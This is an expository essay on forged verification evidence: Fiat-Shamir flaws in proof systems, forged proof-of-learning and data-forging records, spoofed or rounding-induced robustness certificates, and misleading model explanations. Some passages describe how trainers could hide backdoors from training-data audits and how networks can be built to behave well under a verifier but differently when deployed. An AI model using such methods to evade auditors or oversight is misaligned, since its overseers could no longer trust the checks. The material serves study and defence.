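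The most easily overlooked omission concerns a challenge that the prover never has to answer. To save work, a verifier often combines two checks into one. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which two equations fail, so that both should be zero. The verifier picks a random number u and checks only that

e₁ + u × e₂ = 0

Two errors will almost never cancel if the prover has to choose its messages before it learns u. But if it knows beforehand that u = 5, it can choose errors of −10 and 2, which cancel exactly.

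In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov report finding this flaw in September 2023 while auditing the PLONK verifier for Linea. Linea processes Ethereum transactions separately and posts proofs of them to the main blockchain. The verifier did hash the claim, but it computed u without hashing the two messages that determine e₁ and e₂. A forger could have gotten any false claim accepted with certainty and used this to take other people's assets.

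Linea had not yet released the verifier. In October 2023, the maintainers of gnark, the library that contained the flaw, issued a critical security advisory and a fix that computes u only after hashing both messages. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may think a challenge used only inside the verifier needs less care than one sent to the prover.

Even code that hashes every message can fail if it joins them ambiguously. Joining the digits of the lists (12, 3) and (1, 23) gives "123" for both, so they have the same hash under any hash function. Some threshold-signature libraries put a separator between items, but the separator could also occur inside an item. A dishonest member could exploit this to recover the group's private key from a single signature. As of mid-2023, the affected libraries included ones maintained by Binance, Taurus and Thorchain. The remedy is to encode the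 data so that different lists never produce the same string.

### Programs that compute the hash themselves

Following the Fiat–Shamir recipe correctly removes all of these flaws, but a proof system can fail even when the programmer follows the recipe exactly.

Cryptographers had known since the early 2000s of protocols that are sound with a random oracle and unsound with every real hash function. Few practitioners worried, because the protocols' inventors had designed them to fail. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same failure in a standard protocol in use. It checks that a program produced a given output, and is based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

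In the GKR protocol, the verifier treats the claimed output as a polynomial and tests it at a random point. It then works backwards through the computation, using new challenges at each layer, until it only has to check a claim about the inputs. If the real output differs from the claimed one, the two polynomials agree at very few points, so the first test should expose the false output.

An attack becomes possible when the program under test can compute the hash function. As it runs, the program can compute which point the verifier will test, then produce an output that differs from the claimed output but matches it at that point. In the earlier polynomial example, if the claimed output corresponds to 3x − 2, the program computes that the challenge will be x = 2 and produces x². The prover can then answer all the remaining challenges honestly, because it did run the program and the verifier's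 only chance to detect the difference has passed.

A different hash function wouldn't help, because the forger could write a program that computes the new one. The attack doesn't contradict the random-oracle proof either, because the attack uses a program that contains a copy of the hash function. The proof doesn't cover such programs, since a random oracle has no code to copy.

Banning programs that compute the hash function used for the challenges isn't practical, because many systems use recursive proofs. A recursive proof covers a program that checks other proofs, and the program has to compute the hash to check them.

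In *How to prove false statements?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the attack real "(albeit wildly contrived)". The forger has to get the verifier to accept a proof about a program that the forger wrote for this purpose. Many blockchain systems each use one program, which their developers publish in advance, and the attack doesn't give a way to forge proofs about it. The attack also isn't evidence that anyone has stolen anything this way.

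A verifier that accepts proofs about strangers' programs is at greater risk. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that for any program and any output, a forger can write a second program that behaves identically to the first on every input, but for which a proof of that output passes even if the output is wrong. Testing what a submitted program does therefore gives no protection, because the attack depends on how the program is written.

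*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to another class of systems. Some proof systems first turn a program into a long list of equations, each stating that the product of two sums equals a third sum, and then prove that the equations have a solution. Fenzi considers systems that generate these equations by running a program that the forger may supply.

If the first challenge is a hash of the program, anyone can compute it before the equations exist. The program can compute it too, and then generate equations that fit a transcript the forger has already prepared. Fenzi shows that this works whenever the generating process is "expressive enough" and a cheating prover can prepare an accepting transcript before the claim is fixed. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable to this attack.

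This mistake is harder to notice than weak Fiat–Shamir. The program determines the equations, so a programmer could reasonably think that hashing the program was the same as hashing the claim. But the equations can still depend on a challenge that should have come after them.

Fenzi proposes deriving the first challenge from the generated equations. If the forger changes any equation, the challenge changes too, and the prepared transcript no longer fits. Fenzi proves that a system with this change is as sound as the underlying protocol is when given the equations directly. The change removes the weakness introduced by generating the equations with a program, but it doesn't fix an underlying protocol that already fails with a real hash function, as the GKR-based one does.

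Cryptographers have proved the transform sound with real hash functions only in special cases, where the hash function has particular properties. For other cases, Ciobotaru and colleagues write that nobody has a general proof based on a well-studied mathematical problem, though people believe the resulting protocols are secure in practice. That belief seems reasonable for a fixed program that many people have read, but much less so for a program that a forger can choose.

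### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

The commitments in these proof systems need separate assumptions. PLONK commonly uses KZG commitments, which rely on a secret number. During setup, someone publishes a list of values computed from the powers of this number, and anyone who knows the number must then destroy it. The security proof by Ciobotaru and colleagues assumes that recovering the number from the list is hard, which nobody has proved. Anyone who recovered it could commit to a polynomial and later pass off false values as belonging to it, even if the code hashed every message correctly.

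In December 2026, people learned that some of the mathematics behind widely used cryptography is weaker than they had believed. On 2 December, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA didn't specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

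Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret. Both had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

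These findings concern cryptography that people now use, unlike the July attack on HAWK and the attack Anthropic published with it on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

Since neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any proof system relies on them. If one does, moving to NIST's standards won't be enough to fix it, because those standards cover key exchange and digital signatures. Its users would need a proof system based on different assumptions, such as Aurora, whose commitments need only a hash function.

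A weakness that has always existed also casts doubt on old proofs, since a forger might have found it first. When Lean's developers fix a kernel bug, anyone can expose an old forgery by running the corrected checker on it. That doesn't work when a hardness assumption fails, because the verifier's code was already correct and will still accept the forgery. The prover would have to produce a new proof in a different system, which is possible only if it still has the data.

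## Training records offered as proof of how a model was made

Training a large neural network takes far more computation than a cryptographic proof system can usually cover in a reasonable time. A simpler approach is for the trainer to keep a record of the training and for a verifier to repeat parts of it. The owner of a stolen model could use such a record to show who trained it, and a regulator could use one to find out what data a company used.

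Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it for disputes over stolen models and for companies that pay outsiders to do part of their training.

### Repeating selected steps

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step t, the software takes a batch of training examples and computes the gradient, which shows how the network's error on that batch varies with each weight. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

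Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η × (gradient on batch t)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. The record also lists the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as η. To check a stretch of training, the verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and arrives at weights W′. It compares these with W, the next checkpoint in the record, and accepts the stretch if

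d(W, W′) ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

A thief might name the stolen weights as the starting point and log almost no training. The verifier therefore also tests whether the first checkpoint looks random. For one small image classifier, about seven training steps were enough to make the weights fail this test.

Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each epoch. An update is the change from one checkpoint to the next, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Jia and colleagues expected honest updates to be small, so a faked jump would stand out.

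They count a false record as a successful forgery only if making it takes less computation than the original training did. A thief who has to use as much computation as the owner gains little from stealing the model.

### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

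Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU combine them in different orders, so their results differ slightly. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences build up. Jia and colleagues measured this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Repeating any single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained networks. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave an error of 96%. Software settings meant to make the calculations deterministic reduced that error only to 57%.

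The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training, with a tolerance δ larger than the error in an honest record and much smaller than the distance between unrelated networks. Any false record whose errors also stay below δ will pass.

### The dispute over cheap forgeries

Jia and colleagues had argued, without a general proof, that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training, partly because running the training steps backwards takes so much. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) contradicted them in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forgeries exploited the scheme's tolerance and its assumption that a dishonest prover could alter the training data.

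The honest run on CIFAR-10 had 200 epochs of 390 steps, which took 78,000 gradient computations. False records of a little over 1,000 steps passed, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that a record of that length takes about 31,000 gradient computations. They also got false records accepted for CIFAR-100, which has more image classes, and for ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection. They suggested building proof-of-learning on cryptographic proofs instead, but expected an "overwhelming overhead".

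Three of the scheme's designers helped write a reply, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* It accepts that the scheme has weaknesses but disputes the experiments. Even the honest records in Zhang and colleagues' tests had errors ten times smaller than the designers had measured, which suggested that the forger and the verifier had used the same machine. The forgers had also chosen the checkpoint interval k, which the verifier should choose. With k = 10 instead of 100, the forgery failed on CIFAR-100.

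A shorter interval k helps the defence because it allows a smaller tolerance δ. But a verifier whose machine differs from the trainer's needs a larger δ to accept honest records, which also makes forgery easier.

The original group soon found worse problems. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion and identified three assumptions the scheme relies on.

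The first assumption, that a fixed δ separates honest noise from false steps, fails when the updates are much smaller than δ. Suppose δ is 0.01, the logged update has length 0.001, and the verifier's recomputed update has the same length but points in the opposite direction. The two results are 0.002 apart, so the verifier accepts. Forged records that exploited this passed even when the verifier checked every update. Faking 100 steps takes about as much computation as running the network forwards on one batch, compared with about 300 batches for honest training.

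Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the updates. Write g for the logged update and g′ for the recomputed one. The verifier then accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, the example above fails, because 0.002 is more than 0.001. The rule also keeps the angle between the updates below 60°, because the difference between g and g′ must be the shortest side of the triangle it forms with them. This rule stopped every forgery known at the time, but nobody has proved that it stops all forgeries.

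There may be no good choice of the tolerance δ. Accepting, say, 99% of honest steps sets a minimum for δ, and accepting no more than 1% of a forger's steps sets a maximum. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, the verifier has to give up one of the two goals.

The scheme also assumes that the checked steps represent the whole record. The verifier checked the largest updates, and because this rule was public, a forger could control which updates were checked. In the experiments, the verifier checked five updates per epoch. The forged record contained five valid updates in each epoch, made large enough to be selected, and the verifier never checked the rest. A forger can't control the selection if the verifier picks steps at random after the trainer has committed to the whole record. The random choice then serves as a challenge, although the chance of exposing a forger depends on how many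 steps are false.

The remaining assumption is that nobody who has the final weights can construct a fully valid record with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues tried to break this assumption by reordering the training data to pull a new network towards the stolen weights, but they found no example whose update moved it closer. Proving the assumption would require settling an open question in learning theory, which is whether knowing where one training run ended makes it easier to find a valid path there. It does for simple models with a single best set of weights, because any complete training run ends at the same place. For deep networks, which have many possible endpoints, the answer is unknown.

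In the meantime, Fang and colleagues recommend that trainers commit to their data with hashes and timestamp the record. A forger then has to prepare all the false data before learning which steps the verifier will check, and can't copy someone else's record and claim to have published it first.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A company that wants to hide its training data presents a harder problem because it did train the model, so it won't be deterred if forging a record takes as much computation as training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They aim for a procedure, which they call proof-of-training-data, that accepts an honest account of the data with high probability and rejects any false account that a prover could feasibly construct. They don't claim to have proved that their checks achieve this.

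One check ties the training to the data. The trainer hashes the whole dataset together with a short number it chooses, and uses the hash as the seed for the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later changes even one bit of the data, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints. The trainer also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be. This works like deriving a challenge from a hash of the prover's earlier messages.

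A second check uses the fact that language models briefly memorise what they have just read. For an example x and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes:

memorisation = (average error on unseen examples) − (error on x)

A model's memory of a piece of training data tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, and then fades. Invented checkpoints don't show this peak, and neither do checkpoints made by blending two real ones. If a trainer joins two separate runs, the model's memory of earlier data disappears at the join.

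The verifier can run this test on every stretch of the record using 1% of the examples, then repeat the training only where something looks wrong. The added tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), and on three models from the Pythia family, the largest of which has a billion. The tests could detect that a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

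Secretly added data is much harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it has never seen. Adding 50% more data to one stretch of the GPT-2 run left the memorisation results unchanged but moved the weights unusually far, which the verifier could notice. A modest addition in a few places would escape both tests. A few examples may be enough for a trainer to insert a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

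The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where training generates the data, so the trainer can't hash it beforehand. And the trainer has to show the verifier its data, weights and code.

### Claiming that the model saw different data

A trainer could also keep the real checkpoints and lie about the batches. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced this attack, called data forging. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their personal data. If a different batch, without that person's data, leads to nearly the same weights, the company can present a record in which the data never appears and claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

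*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record. Let g(θ, x) be the result of updating weights θ with batch x. Each logged pair must satisfy

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

The condition doesn't require xᵢ to be the batch the trainer used. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any ε above zero, two datasets drawn from the same source will almost certainly contain interchangeable batches if the batches are large enough. This is because the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples, and averages over very large samples from the same source are nearly equal.

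Real batches are not that large. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether forged batches could pass as rounding noise. They trained four small networks on images, text and tables, and measured how much honest recomputations differed. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the largest differences were of about this size:

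| Software setting | Same GPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

When every example in a batch had to be replaced, the forgeries' error was at least 10,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format common in AI training, it was still about 100 times the honest error. A verifier who has measured the noise can easily reject such records.

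Replacing one example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training. But a trainer normally uses each example once per epoch, so the forger has to find a good replacement in every epoch. The results varied widely during training and were worst when the network still had a large error on the example. I would not treat this difficulty as complete protection for a person who wants one record deleted, since forgeries come closest to passing when only one record is replaced.

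Researchers disagree about whether a verifier should tolerate any error. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and co-authors want the allowed error, ε, set to zero, on the grounds that the same software on the same hardware should give identical results. Baluta's group proved that the existing forging methods can never achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. A verifier that measured an error of 10⁻⁸ on its own GPU and set ε accordingly would reject an honest record from a different GPU, where the error can reach 10⁻⁶.

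### Exact replay on different machines

Recent work removes that obstacle for trainers who are willing to change their software. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of its main training run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* how they did this:

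- Every machine adds numbers in the same order and rounds at the same points.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The order of the training data doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work.

The verifier can now set the tolerance δ to zero without rejecting honest records, so forgers can no longer hide false steps within it. However, the core matrix operations run several times slower than in standard software. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation for any single auditor, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers to check different steps, though a false step can still go undetected if nobody checks it.

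Other designers consider exact replay impractical for training that has to run at full speed. *OVIG* (2026) keeps a tolerance for differences between gradients and sets it from measurements of honest runs. Fang and colleagues' question about what a forger can fit inside the tolerance still applies to such a scheme.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random replay with a short fingerprint of the weights at every step. Changing only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint, so a forger trying to preserve it has to change many, which replay is more likely to expose. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

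To get this speed, Liu and Sharma rely on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. They also have to assume that the trainer can't extract the program's code or imitate it. This assumption is a weak point in a scheme meant for untrusted trainers, because anyone who worked out how the program signs records could sign a false one. Their design can use a cryptographic proof instead of the obscured program, but that takes more computation.

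### Cryptographic proofs of training

A succinct cryptographic proof could cover every training step without showing the verifier the data. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 2 billion would take nearly 200 seconds per update, and training runs have many thousands of updates.

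Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller dataset, is more realistic to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting model, proofs for each epoch, and a final proof tied to the finished model. A valid proof shows that the committed data produced that model, but not that the data is harmless or that the trainer had the right to use it.

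### Checking training under a treaty

Governments might want to verify that a rival country is complying with limits on AI development when neither side will hand over its models and data to the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending the full training record to a data centre that both sides trust, where parts of the training run would be repeated. This could confirm almost any property of the run, including the model's design and its data.

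A perfect record of one training run does not show whether the developer carried out a second run and never reported it. The same report therefore proposes that individual AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, preferably with a signature. Inspectors could then ask the developer for a training record that accounts for the snapshots. In June 2025, the report estimated that this was one to five years away. The developer would also have to show that no other feasible record fits the same snapshots, which brings back the problem of data forging.

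## Robustness certificates attached to wrong classifications

A training record is evidence of how a developer made a model. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model also needs to know how it behaves. An attacker can usually make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

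A robustness certificate states a distance R and guarantees that every image closer than R to the input gets the same label as the input, whether or not that label is right.

### How randomised smoothing arrives at a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee behind one widely used method. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then:

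R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) and Φ⁻¹(0.1) are about 1.28 and −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each.

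The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Among all classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the original cloud, the least robust gives that label to a fraction Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the shifted cloud. With σ = 0.5, this fraction is 61% at d = 0.5 and falls to one half at d = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

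Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it, typically from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. That limit applies to a single run, so it doesn't hold if a prover can repeat the sampling and submit only the best result.

The calculation doesn't use the correct label. If 90% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph are classified as "dog", the radius is again 0.64. Cohen and colleagues reported that one classifier tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave the right answer for 67% of images, and gave the right answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49%. Calculating the second figure required the true labels, which a user with a new photograph doesn't have.

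### Spoofed certificates

An image can have a large certified radius even if someone has tampered with it, as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses*. Earlier attacks had looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, which tends to leave the image close to the boundary between two labels, where certified radii are small. Ghiasi and colleagues instead allowed large changes, provided they were smooth and kept the colours natural, and searched for images whose noisy copies nearly all received the same wrong label. One of the resulting images showed a black swan but was certified as a hook.

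They tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, the set of small images also used in the proof-of-learning experiments. In CIFAR-10, the less restricted of their two methods succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. The average radii were:

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Altered, wrongly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
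| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary states that the altered images had larger radii on average. This is true of CIFAR-10, where trusting only large radii would have favoured the forgeries. On ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. But the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even at σ = 1.00, the radii of the altered and original images overlap too much for a threshold to separate them reliably.

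The problem also affects certificates that don't use smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, a way of training networks so that a verifier can certify them by range analysis, as the Linux verifier does with registers. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier computes such ranges through every layer to the final scores, and issues a certificate if the top label must keep the highest score. When the certificates covered changes of up to 8 brightness levels in every pixel value, the verifier certified about 33% of the altered images with a wrong label, and only about 28% of natural images with the right one.

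### Why the theorem survives

These certificates are all true. Suppose the classifier labels a natural image x correctly but gives the altered image x′ a wrong label with certified radius R. Every image closer than R to x′ gets the same wrong label. Since x gets a different label, it must be at least R away from x′, so the attacker must have moved the image at least that far.

A change too slight to notice can still move an image a large distance. A standard ImageNet input consists of 150,528 numbers. Raising each by one brightness level moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is more than any average radius in the table, and nobody would see the difference. As with the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the verifier correctly accepts a true statement, and the user mistakes it for a different one.

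Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a certificate doesn't show whether an image is clean or adversarial, and describes an attack guided by certificates. The attack found the smallest harmful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. This makes sense because a published radius shows an attacker how far from the image a search can begin without missing a smaller change.

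### False certificates from rounding

A certificate can also be false in the strict sense, with a differently labelled image inside the stated radius. The usual cause is that the proof treats the network's numbers as exact, while the computer rounds them. (The same rounding forces checks of training records to allow a tolerance.)

A robustness verifier typically calculates the smallest margin by which the top label leads any other label, over all images within the permitted distance. It issues a certificate if that margin is above zero. When the margin is 0.0000001 and rounding can shift the scores by ten times as much, the calculated margin may have the wrong sign.

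Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to construct actual counterexamples. They trained robust networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, and checked them with MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which is designed to either prove a claim or find a counterexample. They adjusted the brightness of natural images to find some that MIPVerify only narrowly certified, then found images within the permitted distance of these that the running network labelled differently. They found counterexamples for five standard ways of computing the same network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. These round differently, so each needs its own counterexamples.

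In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin and colleagues found false certificates in a simpler setting. A linear classifier might choose between two labels by the sign of 3x + 4y − 10. At the point (4, 2) the value is 10, and dividing by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives a distance of exactly 2 to the boundary. In exact arithmetic, no shorter move can change the label. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, a point between the two distances can get the other label, which contradicts the certificate. Jin and colleagues found such points for linear models and for a neural network whose radius came from a prominent verifier. Rounding can also affect the measured size of the attacker's change, so they ran a stricter test that counted only changes whose exact size was below the radius. The attacks succeeded less often in this test, but still more than the 0% that the certificates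 guaranteed.

These failures involve images at the edge of what the certificate covers, so they hardly matter to someone who wants general assurance about a network they trained themselves, but they matter far more when a stranger supplies the network. Jia and Rinard give the example of a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. They show that a dishonest supplier could design a network for which CROWN, a faster verifier that may decline to answer, gives a wrong result.

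*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks that fool even verifiers considered sound. They contain neurons that react to the precision or order of the computer's calculations. A supplier can build such neurons into any network, using a method that Zombori and co-authors published in 2021, and make them switch on whatever behaviour the supplier chooses. The network can then behave well in the setting the verifier analysed but badly on the customer's machine. The trusted base of a robustness certificate therefore includes the hardware and software that will run the network.

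### Rounding outwards

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the margin is 1 − 3 × (1/3), which is exactly zero and so shouldn't earn a certificate.

- With ordinary rounding, 1/3 becomes 0.333, three times that is 0.999, and the margin comes out as 0.001. The verifier wrongly issues a certificate.
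- With outward rounding, 1/3 lies between 0.333 and 0.334, and three times that lies between 0.999 and 1.01. The margin lies between −0.01 and 0.001. Since it could be negative, the verifier declines.

The ranges widen with each calculation, so the verifier also rejects some robust networks. To cover the deployed network, the ranges must also include its rounding errors, which depend on how the software does the calculation. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers include these errors for the most direct method of multiplying and adding, but that nobody had studied how well this approach works for the faster methods common on graphics processors.

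Another suggested solution is to use quantised networks, which work with whole numbers that a computer can add in any order with the same result, as long as the totals fit in the format. Fixing the order of every calculation, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, should also help, provided the verifier models exactly that order.

### How often the tools are wrong

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives some idea of how reliable these tools are. Each problem consists of a network and a property, such as robustness around a particular image. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If it answers that the property fails, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers test by running the network. It supplies no evidence when it answers that the property holds, and the organisers count that answer as wrong only if another tool finds a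 valid counterexample.

In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the contest twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' machine, and then also those that missed by up to a millionth. The number of wrong answers, which includes missing counterexamples, rose from 62 to 495:

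| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

All 433 extra errors were reports that a property holds. Most came from SobolBox, which searches for violations and can report that a property holds when its search suggests there are none. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The other two tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, had no errors under either rule.

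Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that allowing a tolerance when checking counterexamples changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the loosened version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance still earns full points for the tool that found it, but no longer counts against other tools. The organisers also test every counterexample with the same version of the same software.

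Five of the 13 tools in the main 2026 contest had no recorded errors. α,β-CROWN won again, with 3,164 correct answers and one error. NeuralSAT had 94 errors (3.4% of its answers), 86 of them on a single set of sentence classifiers. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. These totals include both bad counterexamples and false claims that a property holds, so they don't give the rate of false certificates. The errors also occurred on problems that researchers set in good faith, not on attempted forgeries.

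Some false claims probably go uncounted. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT answered every time that the property holds, while the next best tool proved only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full credit. It may have been better at these problems, but the designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. Two other sets are more informative because their designers either knew every correct answer in advance or planted counterexamples that are hard to find.

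### Proofs that a second program can check

The organisers' longer-term goal is to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Many verifiers split a problem into cases until each is simple enough to settle with linear inequalities. For each case, a proof can show how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For example, x + y ≥ 5, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 can't all be true, because adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 4. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and redo the sums, which it can do without rounding by using exact fractions.

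Such a checker can be much smaller than the verifier, so it is realistic to prove the checker correct in a proof assistant, as Breitner and Claude did with con-leche. Users would then no longer have to trust the verifier's code. That would be useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with no recorded errors.

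A checked proof in exact fractions would still describe an idealised network that never rounds. It would cover the network on the customer's machine only if it also bounded that machine's rounding errors, or if the network used whole numbers throughout.

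## Explanations that satisfy an auditor but misdescribe the model

A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but doesn't explain why the classifier gave that answer. People who are refused a loan or a job usually want an explanation, and laws such as the EU's AI Act can require companies to provide one.

A company may not want to explain its model's decisions accurately. If a bank's model turns people down partly because of their race, an accurate explanation would help those people sue. The bank also keeps its model secret, so an auditor has to rely on a test that the bank knows about, such as comparing the explanation with the model's decisions or running a standard explanation tool. The bank is then the prover, and a forgery is an explanation that passes the test but leaves out the real reason.

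### How a faithful rule can omit discrimination

An explanation of a whole model is often a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short list of rules. Write b(x) for the model's decision about person x, c(x) for the decision under the rules, and X for the people in the test. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree:

fidelity(c) = (number of people x in X with c(x) = b(x)) / |X|

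Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the bank explains that it lends to anyone with a high income.

| Group | Income | Applicants | Model's decision | Decision under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 540 | Lend | Lend |
| A | Low | 360 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | High | 60 | Refuse | Lend |
| B | Low | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |

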